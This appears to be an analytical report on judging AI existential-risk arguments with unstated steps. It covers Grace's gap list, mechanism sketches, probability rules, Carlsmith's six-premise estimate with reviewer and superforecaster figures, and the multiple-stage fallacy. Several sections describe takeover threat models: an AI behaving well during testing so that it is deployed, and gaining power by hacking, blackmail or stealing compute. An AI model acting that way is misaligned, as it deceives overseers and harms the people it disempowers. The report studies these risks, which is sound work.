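# How to evaluate AI risk arguments that contain unspecified intermediate steps

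## What a missing step is and how it differs from a false one

Arguments about AI risk are meant to show that advanced AI could escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many start with very capable machines and end with humans no longer in charge, but give little detail about what happens in between. Critics treat this gap as a reason to think catastrophe is unlikely. Defenders reply that many routes lead to the same outcome, or that people can foresee an outcome without knowing how it will come about. The dispute is hard to judge until we know exactly what is missing from the argument and where.

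In its shortest form the basic argument runs like this:

1. People will build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.
2. The superintelligence will pursue goals.
3. Those goals will be wrong: the AI will be misaligned, pursuing aims its makers did not intend.
4. It will be able to take control from humans.
5. Existential catastrophe follows.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, listed more than a dozen holes in a version of this argument ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). She assumes line 1 is true and considers what would follow. Her version concerns systems only somewhat more capable than the most capable human, which makes line 4 harder to support than it would be for far more capable systems.

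Grace writes that a gap in an argument is "not necessarily unfillable". Someone may already have filled it in writings she has not read, and she might even expect that it can be filled, but she doesn't know what goes in it. The rest of this report uses *missing step* in this sense, to mean a part of an argument that the conclusion needs but whose content nobody has stated.

### Four kinds of missing step

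Grace orders her list by the premise each hole affects. Sorting the holes by what is absent gives a different picture, with four kinds.

Sometimes the missing step is a premise. An AI with the wrong goals, as in line 3, still has no reason to seize control unless it cares enough about outcomes far in the future. Grace gives the example of a player who cares most about winning the current timed chess game, and who therefore should not spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess. So the argument needs a premise like "many misaligned systems will have long-term goals", which the short version lacks. Grace thinks training might produce such goals, but that the economic incentive to produce them could be limited, since people often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead. Once someone writes the premise down, people can argue about whether it is true.

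A second kind of gap is an unnamed mechanism. A mechanism is the sequence of causes by which one state of affairs produces another. Line 4 is the obvious case. The version Grace examines lists skills, such as powerful abilities in technology design and "strategic scheming", without an account of what the AI does with them. She wants more because human power seems to come mostly from pooled knowledge and coordination. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the oceans. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the famously brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An argument that moves from "cleverer than any person" to "stronger than society" therefore has to explain how the first leads to the second. Grace allows that there may be a good explanation,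 since AI systems are probably better than humans at absorbing information and at coordinating.

In other cases the routes are identified, but the argument's proponents have not chosen among them. Superhuman AI might destroy humanity rapidly, or it might gradually come to control the future by accumulating power and resources. Leaving the choice open is logically sound because either route would be enough, but the two need different evidence. The rapid route requires AI that pulls far ahead of everyone else in a short time. The gradual route requires AI systems to keep what they earn, and Grace points out that the proceeds of their work may go to their human owners instead. An objection to one route can leave the other untouched, so critics and defenders can easily end up arguing about different routes.

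In the last kind of missing step, the causes are all specified but a quantity hasn't been measured. A standard reason to expect a rapid route is that AI could help build better AI, which could then build better AI still. Grace does not dispute that such a loop could exist, but she objects that feedback loops run at very different rates. Technology already helps to improve technology, without an explosion. The total amount of thinking that AI systems would add to the world is also unspecified. Grace writes that AI systems probably can't take over if together they are slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably can if they match a million present-day human civilizations. Somewhere between those two levels the conclusion changes from probably false to probably true, and the basic argument doesn't establish where we will be.

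These kinds of missing step overlap. If an argument doesn't say how fast a feedback loop would be, the missing step is a number, but a defender asked why it would be fast will start naming causes, and the missing step becomes a mechanism. Sorting them is still useful because each kind requires different work, such as stating a premise, tracing a process, comparing routes, or measuring something.

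After each gap in the argument, Grace briefly describes what the world might look like "if this gap matters". For the gap about short-term goals, that world is full of clever agents that care about near-term issues and have no use for grand schemes. Such descriptions test whether a step is really missing. If one can coherently describe a world in which every stated step holds and no catastrophe occurs, the conclusion requires more than the stated steps.

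### False premises and invalid inferences

Some entries on Grace's list claim that a stated premise is false rather than that a step is missing. Introductions to AI risk often start from the claim that humanity triumphed over other species because it is more intelligent, and Grace thinks this seems wrong as a claim about individual intelligence. She makes a similar complaint about the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that human values are "fragile", meaning that leaving out one ingredient, such as our dislike of boredom, would make the resulting future nearly worthless. Grace replies that human faces are fragile by that standard too, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but a system that learns faces from many examples almost never leaves out the nose.

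Someone defending an argument against the charge that a premise is false must produce evidence for the premise or replace it. If the charge is instead that a step is missing, the defender must first state the step, because no one can assess whether it is true until then. A missing step leaves the amount of support for the conclusion uncertain, whereas a premise known to be false gives the conclusion no support, though the conclusion might still be true for other reasons.

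An inference is invalid when the premises could all be true and the conclusion still false. Grace suspects that the word "goal-directed" causes a problem of this sort. There may well be economic pressure towards AI that pursues goals in a loose sense, but the later parts of the argument depend on a much stricter sense, that of a utility maximizer, which always does whatever gets it the most of some particular quantity. Grace imagines a machine made of a huge number of "if this, then that" reflexes which reliably tidies a house. It doesn't look for strange new ways of making the house tidy, and nothing pushes it to become a maximizer. If "goal-directed" has the loose meaning in line 2 and the strict meaning by line 4, each line can look true by itself, but the conclusion doesn't follow.

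A slide between two meanings of a term is very close to a missing step, because adding a premise can make any invalid argument valid. The premise "if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion" always works, but it is useless. A useful repair adds a premise that someone could have independent grounds to believe. Here the candidate would be that loosely goal-directed systems tend to turn into strict maximizers. Some theorists argue for this on the grounds that a system with inconsistent preferences has reason to make them consistent. Grace answers that fixing one inconsistency can leave the whole just as inconsistent as before. One can therefore read the gap as a slide between two meanings or as an unstated premise. The second reading is more charitable and more productive, since it leaves a claim to investigate.

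A critic can show that something is wrong with an argument without locating the flaw. Grace takes the whole argument and replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, it is hard to give them good ones, and they do things far beyond the ability of any single human. The argument would then lead us to expect corporations to end humanity, which hardly anyone believes. A natural reply is that corporations consist of humans who can rein them in, or that they aren't smart or coherent enough. Grace's point is that the original argument must then mention these differences, because its conclusion depends on them. The comparison doesn't settle which difference matters, but it makes it hard to claim that the argument's five lines are sufficient as they stand.

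### Mechanism sketches

Philosophers of science have a more exact vocabulary for unnamed mechanisms. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a start to a finish. For example, one nerve cell signals to another by releasing molecules that drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. Such a process can be drawn as A → B → C, where the letters stand for stages and the arrows for the activities that lead from each stage to the next. A missing arrow is an activity that nobody can specify.

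Machamer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of incomplete description. A *mechanism schema* leaves out detail that scientists know how to supply. "DNA → RNA → protein" is a schema because a biologist can fill in each arrow. A *mechanism sketch* has gaps that nobody yet knows how to fill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) treats the difference as a matter of degree, and adds that leaving out detail doesn't by itself make a model deficient, since every model does it. Likewise, critics can't fault an AI risk argument merely for leaving out detail. The claim that an AI "copies itself to another computer" omits commands that plenty of people could provide, whereas the claim that an AI "outmanoeuvres humanity" is a sketch because it omits steps that nobody yet knows how to fill in.

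Words like "outmanoeuvres" are what Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, calls filler terms. Examples from neuroscience include "encode", "process" and "represent", which can name an activity without explaining what it is. Filler terms are harmless when they are acknowledged as placeholders or when a known mechanism can replace them. They do damage when people forget that they are provisional, because the result is "only an illusion of understanding".

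The history of research on protein synthesis includes both a missing step and a false one. Proteins are chains of amino acids in a definite order. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of how cells make them, which covered the energy supply and the site of assembly but had no step that put the amino acids in order. James Watson's 1954 diagram included such a step. Watson adapted an idea from the physicist George Gamow and proposed that RNA has holes of different shapes, that each amino acid drops into the hole that fits it, and that neighbours then bond. According to Machamer and colleagues, this step was plausible because it could produce the right order and agreed with the evidence that RNA was involved, but it was wrong. The RNA at the assembly site turned out to be very similar across species whose DNA differs greatly, so it was unlikely to hold enough different shapes to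 order so many different proteins. Biologists later found the real ordering step, in which a messenger RNA carries the sequence and transfer RNAs bring the matching amino acids.

Zamecnik's diagram left blank the step that Watson's got wrong. Filling a gap with a definite story can replace a missing step with a false one, and the fuller account may well be more persuasive. Craver would class Watson's holes as a *how-possibly* model, which describes how parts might produce a result, rather than a *how-actually* model, which describes how they do. A detailed story of an AI takeover is also a how-possibly model. It can answer the objection that no route is conceivable, but it doesn't show that events would go that way.

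The biological case was much easier in one respect. Everybody knew that cells make proteins, so a missing step left the explanation incomplete but cast no doubt on the outcome. With AI, the outcome is in dispute, and the steps are supposed to be the reason for believing in it. A missing step can therefore weaken the AI argument, and how much it does so is a question about probability.

### Three rules of probability

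The conditional probability P(B | A), read "the probability of B given A", is the probability of B on the assumption that A is true. Orloff and Bloom explain in *Conditional Probability, Independence and Bayes' Theorem* that it shows how a probability changes when we have extra information. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses the example of a pack of cards. The chance of drawing the ace of hearts is 1/52, but it rises to 1/26 if we glimpse that the card is red.

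The chain rule covers "and":

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

If there is a 60% chance that people build superintelligence this century (A), and a 20% chance that it escapes control if they do (B given A), the chance of both is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, or 12%. All the AI figures here are made up to show the arithmetic. The 20% has to be the probability of escape given that superintelligence is built. The overall probability of escape is already 12%, because an escape requires superintelligence, so multiplying it by 60% again would count the doubt about A twice and give about 7%.

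For "or" the rule is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Suppose inventing better weapons has a 30% chance of giving an AI control, and persuading people to hand over power has a 20% chance. If the two are independent, meaning neither makes the other more or less likely, the chance that both would work is 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%, and the chance that at least one would work is 30 + 20 − 6 = 44%. The chance of at least one working falls to 30% if persuasion would work only in cases where the weapons would too, and rises to 50% if the two could never both work.

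Decomposition means splitting the probability of an outcome into probabilities of steps and then combining them. An argument is *conjunctive* if the outcome requires every one of several conditions, and *disjunctive* if any one of them is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Joseph Carlsmith's six-condition account of AI risk as an example of a conjunctive model and an account by Nate Soares as an example of a disjunctive one. The probability of a conjunctive disaster is at most that of its least probable condition, while a disjunctive disaster is at least as probable as its most probable condition. The entry adds that both models are simplifications, since a real disaster might require either A and B together or C alone.

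The law of total probability is the most useful of the three for missing steps:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) + P(not A) × P(C | not A)

We can estimate the probability of an argument's conclusion despite a missing step by considering each way of filling the gap and weighting it by how likely it is. For example, nobody has measured how fast AI can improve AI. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI improves AI quickly, and that the probability of catastrophe is 50% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. The overall probability of catastrophe is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22, or 22%.

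The same sum shows roughly how much a gap matters. Here the answer must lie between 10% and 50%, a wide range, whatever probability we give the fast loop. If the two conditional figures had been 25% and 20%, learning the speed would hardly change the answer, and the missing step would be minor. The conditional figures are themselves judgments and may depend on further missing steps.

### "Not stated" and "does not exist"

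The fact that an author states no mechanism does not show that no mechanism exists. The author may have left it out for brevity, or because nobody knows it yet, and neither would stop it from operating. In 1953, cells were putting amino acids in the right order even though nobody yet knew how. Grace's list is mostly evidence that mechanisms have not been stated. She describes it as arguments that occurred to her, not an exhaustive review of the literature.

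Even so, the first claim can be evidence for the second. Stephens shows that absence of evidence is often evidence of absence, despite the popular saying. If there are no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin, that is some evidence that no bear has visited. This inference works only if someone has looked for tracks, and if tracks are more likely when a bear has visited than when none has, given everything else one knows. If a friend staying at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, clean snow is not evidence that no bear came.

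For AI, start with a 50% probability that some workable mechanism for taking control exists. Suppose a good search would turn up a convincing candidate 80% of the time if a workable mechanism exists, and 10% of the time if none does (a false alarm, like Watson's holes). If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to about 18%. If the search is poor and would find an existing mechanism only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 47%. If nobody searches, it stays at 50%.

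So a critic who points out that a mechanism is unnamed must also argue that competent people looked for one and would probably have recognized it if it were there. Defenders tend to deny the second claim, saying that a superintelligence would use methods its human opponents could not think of. That would make the AI case similar to that of the friend who covers the tracks.

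## Splitting the risk into steps and multiplying: Carlsmith's six premises

One way to handle missing steps is to write down every condition the conclusion needs and put a probability on each. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true:

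1. *Timelines* (65%): it becomes possible and affordable to build "APS" systems, a kind of capable planning AI defined below.
2. *Incentives* (80%): people have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. *Alignment difficulty* (40%): it is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. *High-impact failures* (65%): some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
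5. *Disempowerment* (40%): the power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. *Catastrophe* (95%): this loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

An APS system has three properties. Its capabilities are *advanced*, meaning that it beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or political strategy. It *plans*, using a model of the world to choose actions in pursuit of objectives. It is also *strategically aware*, meaning that its model covers what would happen if it gained or lost power over people. Carlsmith deliberately set a lower bar than superintelligence, accepting that some systems that clear it might not be very threatening.

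### The reasons behind the numbers

The 65% for Timelines is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which draws on expert opinion and on research at Open Philanthropy. That research included a model by Ajeya Cotra, which uses the human brain as a reference point, extrapolates trends in machine learning, and puts the probability of "transformative" AI by 2070 above 65%.

Carlsmith's main reason for accepting Incentives is that planning is useful. Running a company or a research programme means pursuing a goal in a complicated setting with few chances for trial and error, and a planner with a good model of the world is well suited to that. The other 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialised tools will do the work without any planning agent. Carlsmith takes this seriously because predictions of the form "humans need Y to do X, so AI will too" have a poor record.

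The premise that alignment is difficult rests on the idea that power helps with almost any objective, so a planner with the wrong objectives has a reason to seek it. Developers also choose systems by their scores on measurable behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives. Carlsmith still gives this premise a probability of only 40%, because a system needs to behave well only in the situations it actually meets, and training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot.

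The threshold for the High-impact failures premise is a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. The premise is less likely to hold because smaller failures would probably come first and prompt fixes, and because nearly everyone has an interest in avoiding mistakes on that scale. But many developers with different levels of caution would be competing with one another, which raises the risk.

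Carlsmith gives Disempowerment only 40% because moving from a trillion dollars of damage to the loss of all human power is a very large step. He doesn't go lower, since a world that has already failed to prevent the damage is in a bad position to stop what follows. He admits he hasn't thought much about the last premise, Catastrophe.

By the chain rule, the probability that all six premises are true is

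0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. A catastrophe could also happen with one of the premises false, for instance if somebody built APS systems out of curiosity without any strong incentive, so the product is a lower bound. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The number is also unstable. With low-end and high-end figures for the premises it ranges from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which considerations came to mind. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the estimate to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises moved.

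### Which missing steps the split exposes

The five-line argument in the previous section goes from wrong goals to a loss of control and leaves out the step where somebody puts the AI to use. Carlsmith's version makes this step explicit. If engineers couldn't stop planes from crashing, we would expect people not to fly, and we might likewise expect developers to keep a dangerous AI switched off.

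Carlsmith answers that the systems to worry about are the ones that pass their tests. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans and will design vaccines or win elections in return for food and entertainment. Even people who suspected that the chimpanzees might one day seize power would find it hard to leave them in the laboratory during a pandemic, or while a rival was using them. Each decision to deploy might carry only a little risk, but the risk adds up across many developers. An AI could also behave well during testing because it wanted to be deployed.

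The other large gap is in the disempowerment premise, which leaves open how an AI would gain and keep power. Carlsmith lists about a dozen factors, including hacking, buying or stealing computing power, paying or blackmailing people, developing technology and making weapons. He also notes obstacles: chip factories cost billions of dollars, experiments take time, and defenders will have advanced AI too. In the terms used earlier, the factors he lists are how-possibly routes. He expects a real case to involve mechanisms that we are "in a very poor position to anticipate".

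### What stays inside a single number

The single figure of 40% covers all those routes and any that nobody has thought of. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who reviewed the report, says he has difficulty picturing the world in which humans have lost power, how the AI systems would be exerting theirs, and what path would lead there. He gives this as one reason why it is hard to put a probability on the report's central claim. Carlsmith replied that humans could be killed, imprisoned, or simply deprived of resources and opportunities. This makes the outcome clearer but doesn't explain how it would come about.

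The 40% also takes into account the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Carlsmith doesn't assume a fast takeoff, but thinks one would leave less time to correct failures. For example, one reader might give a fast takeoff a 25% chance, and put the chance of disempowerment at 70% if takeoff is fast and 30% if it is slow, which comes to 40% overall. Another might think speed makes no difference and say 40% either way. If takeoff turns out to be slow, the first reader should drop to 30% and the second should stay at 40%, which nobody could predict from their overall estimates alone.

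Dividing the premises further can show more of the intermediate steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) recasts Carlsmith's premises as a somewhat different set of claims, including that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in deployment. An AI that behaves well only when tested would need this ability, but Carlsmith discusses it without giving it a separate probability. There is no natural place to stop dividing, so the number of steps in an argument is partly the author's choice.

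### The same argument with fewer premises, and turned round

That choice could affect the answer. If people are reluctant to put any premise very close to 100%, each extra premise will pull the product down, a charge that the next section takes up. Carlsmith added an appendix partly to check for this. It calls the original a "negative" argument, because it concludes that things go badly, and offers a shorter negative version with three premises:

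- APS systems become feasible: 65%.
- Aligning them is much harder than building misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy: 35%.
- Deployed misaligned systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe: 20%.

The product is 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 = 4.6%, which again rounds to 5%. The total hardly changes because Carlsmith deliberately kept the numbers consistent, but readers have to make different judgments. The 35% is no longer conditional on strong incentives, so it is an average over worlds with and without them. Taking Carlsmith's original figures at face value, the second premise would have a 15% chance in a world without strong incentives, since 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%. The final 20% now covers the trillion dollars of damage, the spread to all of humanity and the moral judgment about the result, which readers must estimate as a single probability.

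The short version should give a slightly higher total than the long one because it requires less, but it gives 4.6% and the long one gives 5.1%. Carlsmith regards differences of this size as noise, and the mismatch gives some idea of how precise the figures are.

The "positive" versions list the ways in which things could go well. Humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe if APS systems don't become feasible (35%), *or* they do but alignment isn't much harder (65%), *or* it is but the misaligned systems don't disempower us (80%). Each percentage assumes that the earlier escapes have failed, so the sum is

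0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80 ≈ 0.95

The same numbers can be presented as a conjunctive argument for catastrophe or a disjunctive argument for safety, and the two can feel quite different. In the online discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one reader restated the 5% as 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, and called that "an awful lot of confidence". That reader now thought the prediction of safety needed defending.

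Carlsmith doubts that the appendix does much to reduce bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises before he wrote it. But in the same *Draft report* discussion, he also warns that if we don't split a claim up, we can overlook how many separate things have to go wrong for it to be true.

### Where the reviewers parted

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report. Carlsmith (2021), in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, published twelve of the reviews, a few of them added later. Ten of the reviewers gave figures that fit the six-premise form, one of them leaving out Catastrophe:

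| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
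| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Of the other two, an anonymous computer scientist put the total below 0.001%, and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a three-premise form to estimate more than 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but calls that number "much too low". He and Eli Lifland both objected to how the report frames the risk, and a later section covers their alternatives.

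Because the probabilities are multiplied, the ratio between two people's answers determines how much their disagreement changes the total. By that measure, the reviewers disagreed most on Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment, largely because of the philosopher David Thorstad's low estimates. Thorstad wanted a stronger argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and doubted that any loss of human power would be permanent. Replacing Thorstad's 0.1% and 0.5% for these premises with Carlsmith's 40% for each, while keeping Thorstad's other estimates, raises the total from 0.00002% to 0.7%.

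Garfinkel and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, disagree most on the same two premises. Kokotajlo's estimate is five times as high as Garfinkel's for Alignment difficulty and about three times as high for Disempowerment. These are the premises where the report leaves the most unstated: how well training will control an AI's objectives, and how an AI would get from doing damage to being in charge.

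Kokotajlo's row is also the only one where the stated total differs much from the product. The six figures multiply to 44%, but Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%. In the review, Kokotajlo worried that multiplying many stages gives too low an answer.

The same total can come from opposite views. The philosopher David Wallace and the anonymous engineer both put the risk at 2%. Wallace thought APS systems probably wouldn't arrive by 2070 but would almost certainly cause serious damage if the earlier premises held. The engineer expected the systems to arrive but thought people would learn from early failures in time.

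### Superforecasters estimate the same premises

These reviewers were not a random sample, and most had no measured record as forecasters. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put nearly the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. They first answered alone. They then questioned one another's views on a shared platform, where some other superforecasters joined in, and everyone could revise their answers in May. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, gives the final medians, shown here with the product after each step:

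| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Halfway down the table, the superforecasters are twice as worried as Carlsmith, because they think it more likely that people will be able to build these systems, will want to, and will find them hard to align. They give the later premises lower probabilities than Carlsmith does, and by far the largest gap is on Disempowerment, where Carlsmith's figure is eight times theirs. They also doubt that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards that as largely a question of ethics, where a good forecasting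 record is less relevant.

The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability that all six premises are true was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. Part of the gap may come from multiplying medians. Suppose three people estimate two steps, answering 80% and 10%, 10% and 80%, and 10% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%, yet two of the three people would put the total at 8%. With other answers, the product of the medians can be too high instead, so the gap alone doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. The superforecasters' estimate could be 1% or 0.2%, depending on how one combines their answers.

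On a separate set of questions, the superforecasters gave a higher estimate over a longer period. They put the chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2200 at 6%, assuming AGI arrives by 2070.

Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' estimates. Carlsmith didn't find their written arguments very persuasive, wasn't sure how much to defer to them on questions about the distant future, where their record is less proven, and had expected many thoughtful people to give lower numbers. These reasons seem reasonable, but the superforecasters' 5% for Disempowerment is still a considered judgment by skilled forecasters about the step with the least stated content.

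### The product after the events of 2026

By late 2026, Timelines and Incentives are largely settled. AI companies sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and customers pay a great deal for them, so tools without planning no longer seem likely to be "the only game in town", as Carlsmith put it. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes AI systems that match superforecasters on a standard set of forecasting questions, and one that ranks above their median on questions drawn from markets. Forecasting is only one part of strategy, but Carlsmith's bar for capability is low, and AI systems have more than forty years left to meet it.

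The other premises are unsettled. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that there are still strong reasons to assign substantial probability to alignment being hard, starting with the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. No AI has yet caused anything close to a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power.

As an illustration only, set Timelines and Incentives to 100% and leave everything else as it was. Carlsmith's product becomes

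0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099

or about 10%, roughly double the original. With 95% for each of the two settled premises it is about 9%. The superforecasters' product rises from 0.2% to 0.3%. Wallace and the engineer, who had agreed on 2%, now come out at about 21% and 5% (leaving out Catastrophe for Wallace, who gave no figure for it). Had they published only their totals, nobody could have known that the same news should move them so differently.

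These are not anyone's current estimates, because the later figures were conditional on APS systems arriving at any time before 2070. Carlsmith went no higher than 40% on Alignment difficulty partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress. If the systems arrive early, there is less time to prepare and more time before 2070 for something to go wrong. But the first systems that qualify as APS may be too weak to take power from anyone, and people may learn from their failures. Anyone who updates the estimates for the first two premises therefore has to estimate the other four again.

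## How multiplying steps can push an estimate too low

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an article that gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages Silver said Trump would have to pass: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver thought Trump had at best a 50% chance of passing each one, and six 50% chances multiplied together make about 1.6%.

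Trump won the nomination. That alone doesn't show that 2% was a bad estimate, since unlikely things sometimes happen. But Silver's figures could also be checked partway through. By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages, so Silver's figures implied a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance of passing the last two. Yudkowsky pointed out in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that prediction markets, where people bet on events, put that chance at 74%. A figure that high requires something like a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning at the party convention.

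The comparison is slightly unfair to Silver. His 25% had to cover every way in which Trump might have passed four stages, including narrowly, while traders in March could see how far ahead Trump actually was. Still, 25% is far below 74%, and Silver later judged his original forecast too low. In a May 2016 essay, quoted in the forum thread *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), he wrote that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. He also admitted that he had never built a proper statistical model. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed with that diagnosis and added that the data had pointed towards Trump for a long time. So part of the problem was that Silver gave the data too little weight when making his guesses, which would have been poor however he combined them.

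### Yudkowsky's three charges

Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages an outcome requires, assigns each a probability, multiplies the probabilities, and gets a small number.

Yudkowsky's main criticism is that people don't properly condition each step on the earlier ones. The probability for "Delegate accumulation" should be the probability in a world where Trump has already survived the scrutiny and outlasted most of his rivals. In that world, Silver's August view of Republican voters would already have turned out wrong. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver instead pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to win delegates the following spring. People who know to condition can still make this mistake, because imagining a surprise changes our minds much less than experiencing one.

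Yudkowsky also says that people ignore alternative routes to the outcome. The product is the probability that all the listed stages happen, which equals the probability of the outcome only if the outcome needs every stage. He didn't think this mattered much in Silver's case, though Arbital notes that Trump won so many delegates that the convention fight in the sixth stage never took place.

The remaining objection is that people tend to choose middling probabilities. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and someone splits it into ten necessary steps. To get the right total, the steps must average about 99%. A cautious person who says 90% for each gets 35%, or 12% with twenty steps. Yudkowsky thinks readers of the research on overconfidence are especially likely to do this, since they have learned to distrust anyone who says 99%. A sceptic who wants a low number can also keep adding steps. *Disjunctive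 arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests in its title that believers can make the opposite mistake, by listing many routes to an outcome and slightly overrating the probability of each.

### Kaufman's defence and the forecasters' habit

The worst example Yudkowsky gave was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had listed the things that could go wrong, given each a probability, and concluded that cryonics probably wouldn't work. He answered the criticisms one by one in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

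He wrote that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had said. For example, he thought it unlikely that simulating a revived person would be too expensive, because a world that had reached that step would have very cheap computers. He also saw no serious alternative to scanning the brain and simulating it, and he put the chance of physically reviving the body below 0.1%. He was not looking for a low number, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up.

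Kaufman conceded a point about middling probabilities and later cut down the allowances for "other" problems that his first version had included at several points. Together, these had given a 75% chance of failure for reasons he hadn't specified. Anyone trying to allow for missing steps can make the same mistake, because modest allowances for the unknown at each stage can easily combine to become the largest item in the estimate.

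Kaufman also agreed that it is very hard to adjust fully to a surprise one has only imagined, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. One reader of Yudkowsky's post illustrated the difficulty with Kaufman's own figures, which implied only about a 3% chance that a person would get frozen and stay frozen. If that happened anyway, there would probably be some explanation, such as cryonics having become a big and successful industry, which would also make the research needed for revival more likely. Nearly all the later probabilities on Kaufman's list, which had around thirty entries, would have to change.

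As evidence that the method works, Kaufman cited the conversion funnels that businesses use. Some of the people who see an advertisement click on it, some of those sign up, and some of those pay. He says that estimating each rate and multiplying works much better than guessing the overall rate. But a business can measure each conditional rate directly, for example by counting how many of the people who clicked went on to sign up. No such data exist for how often AI systems that do a trillion dollars of damage go on to disempower humanity. Funnels are therefore evidence that multiplying works with good conditional rates, but they don't show whether people can produce such rates from imagination.

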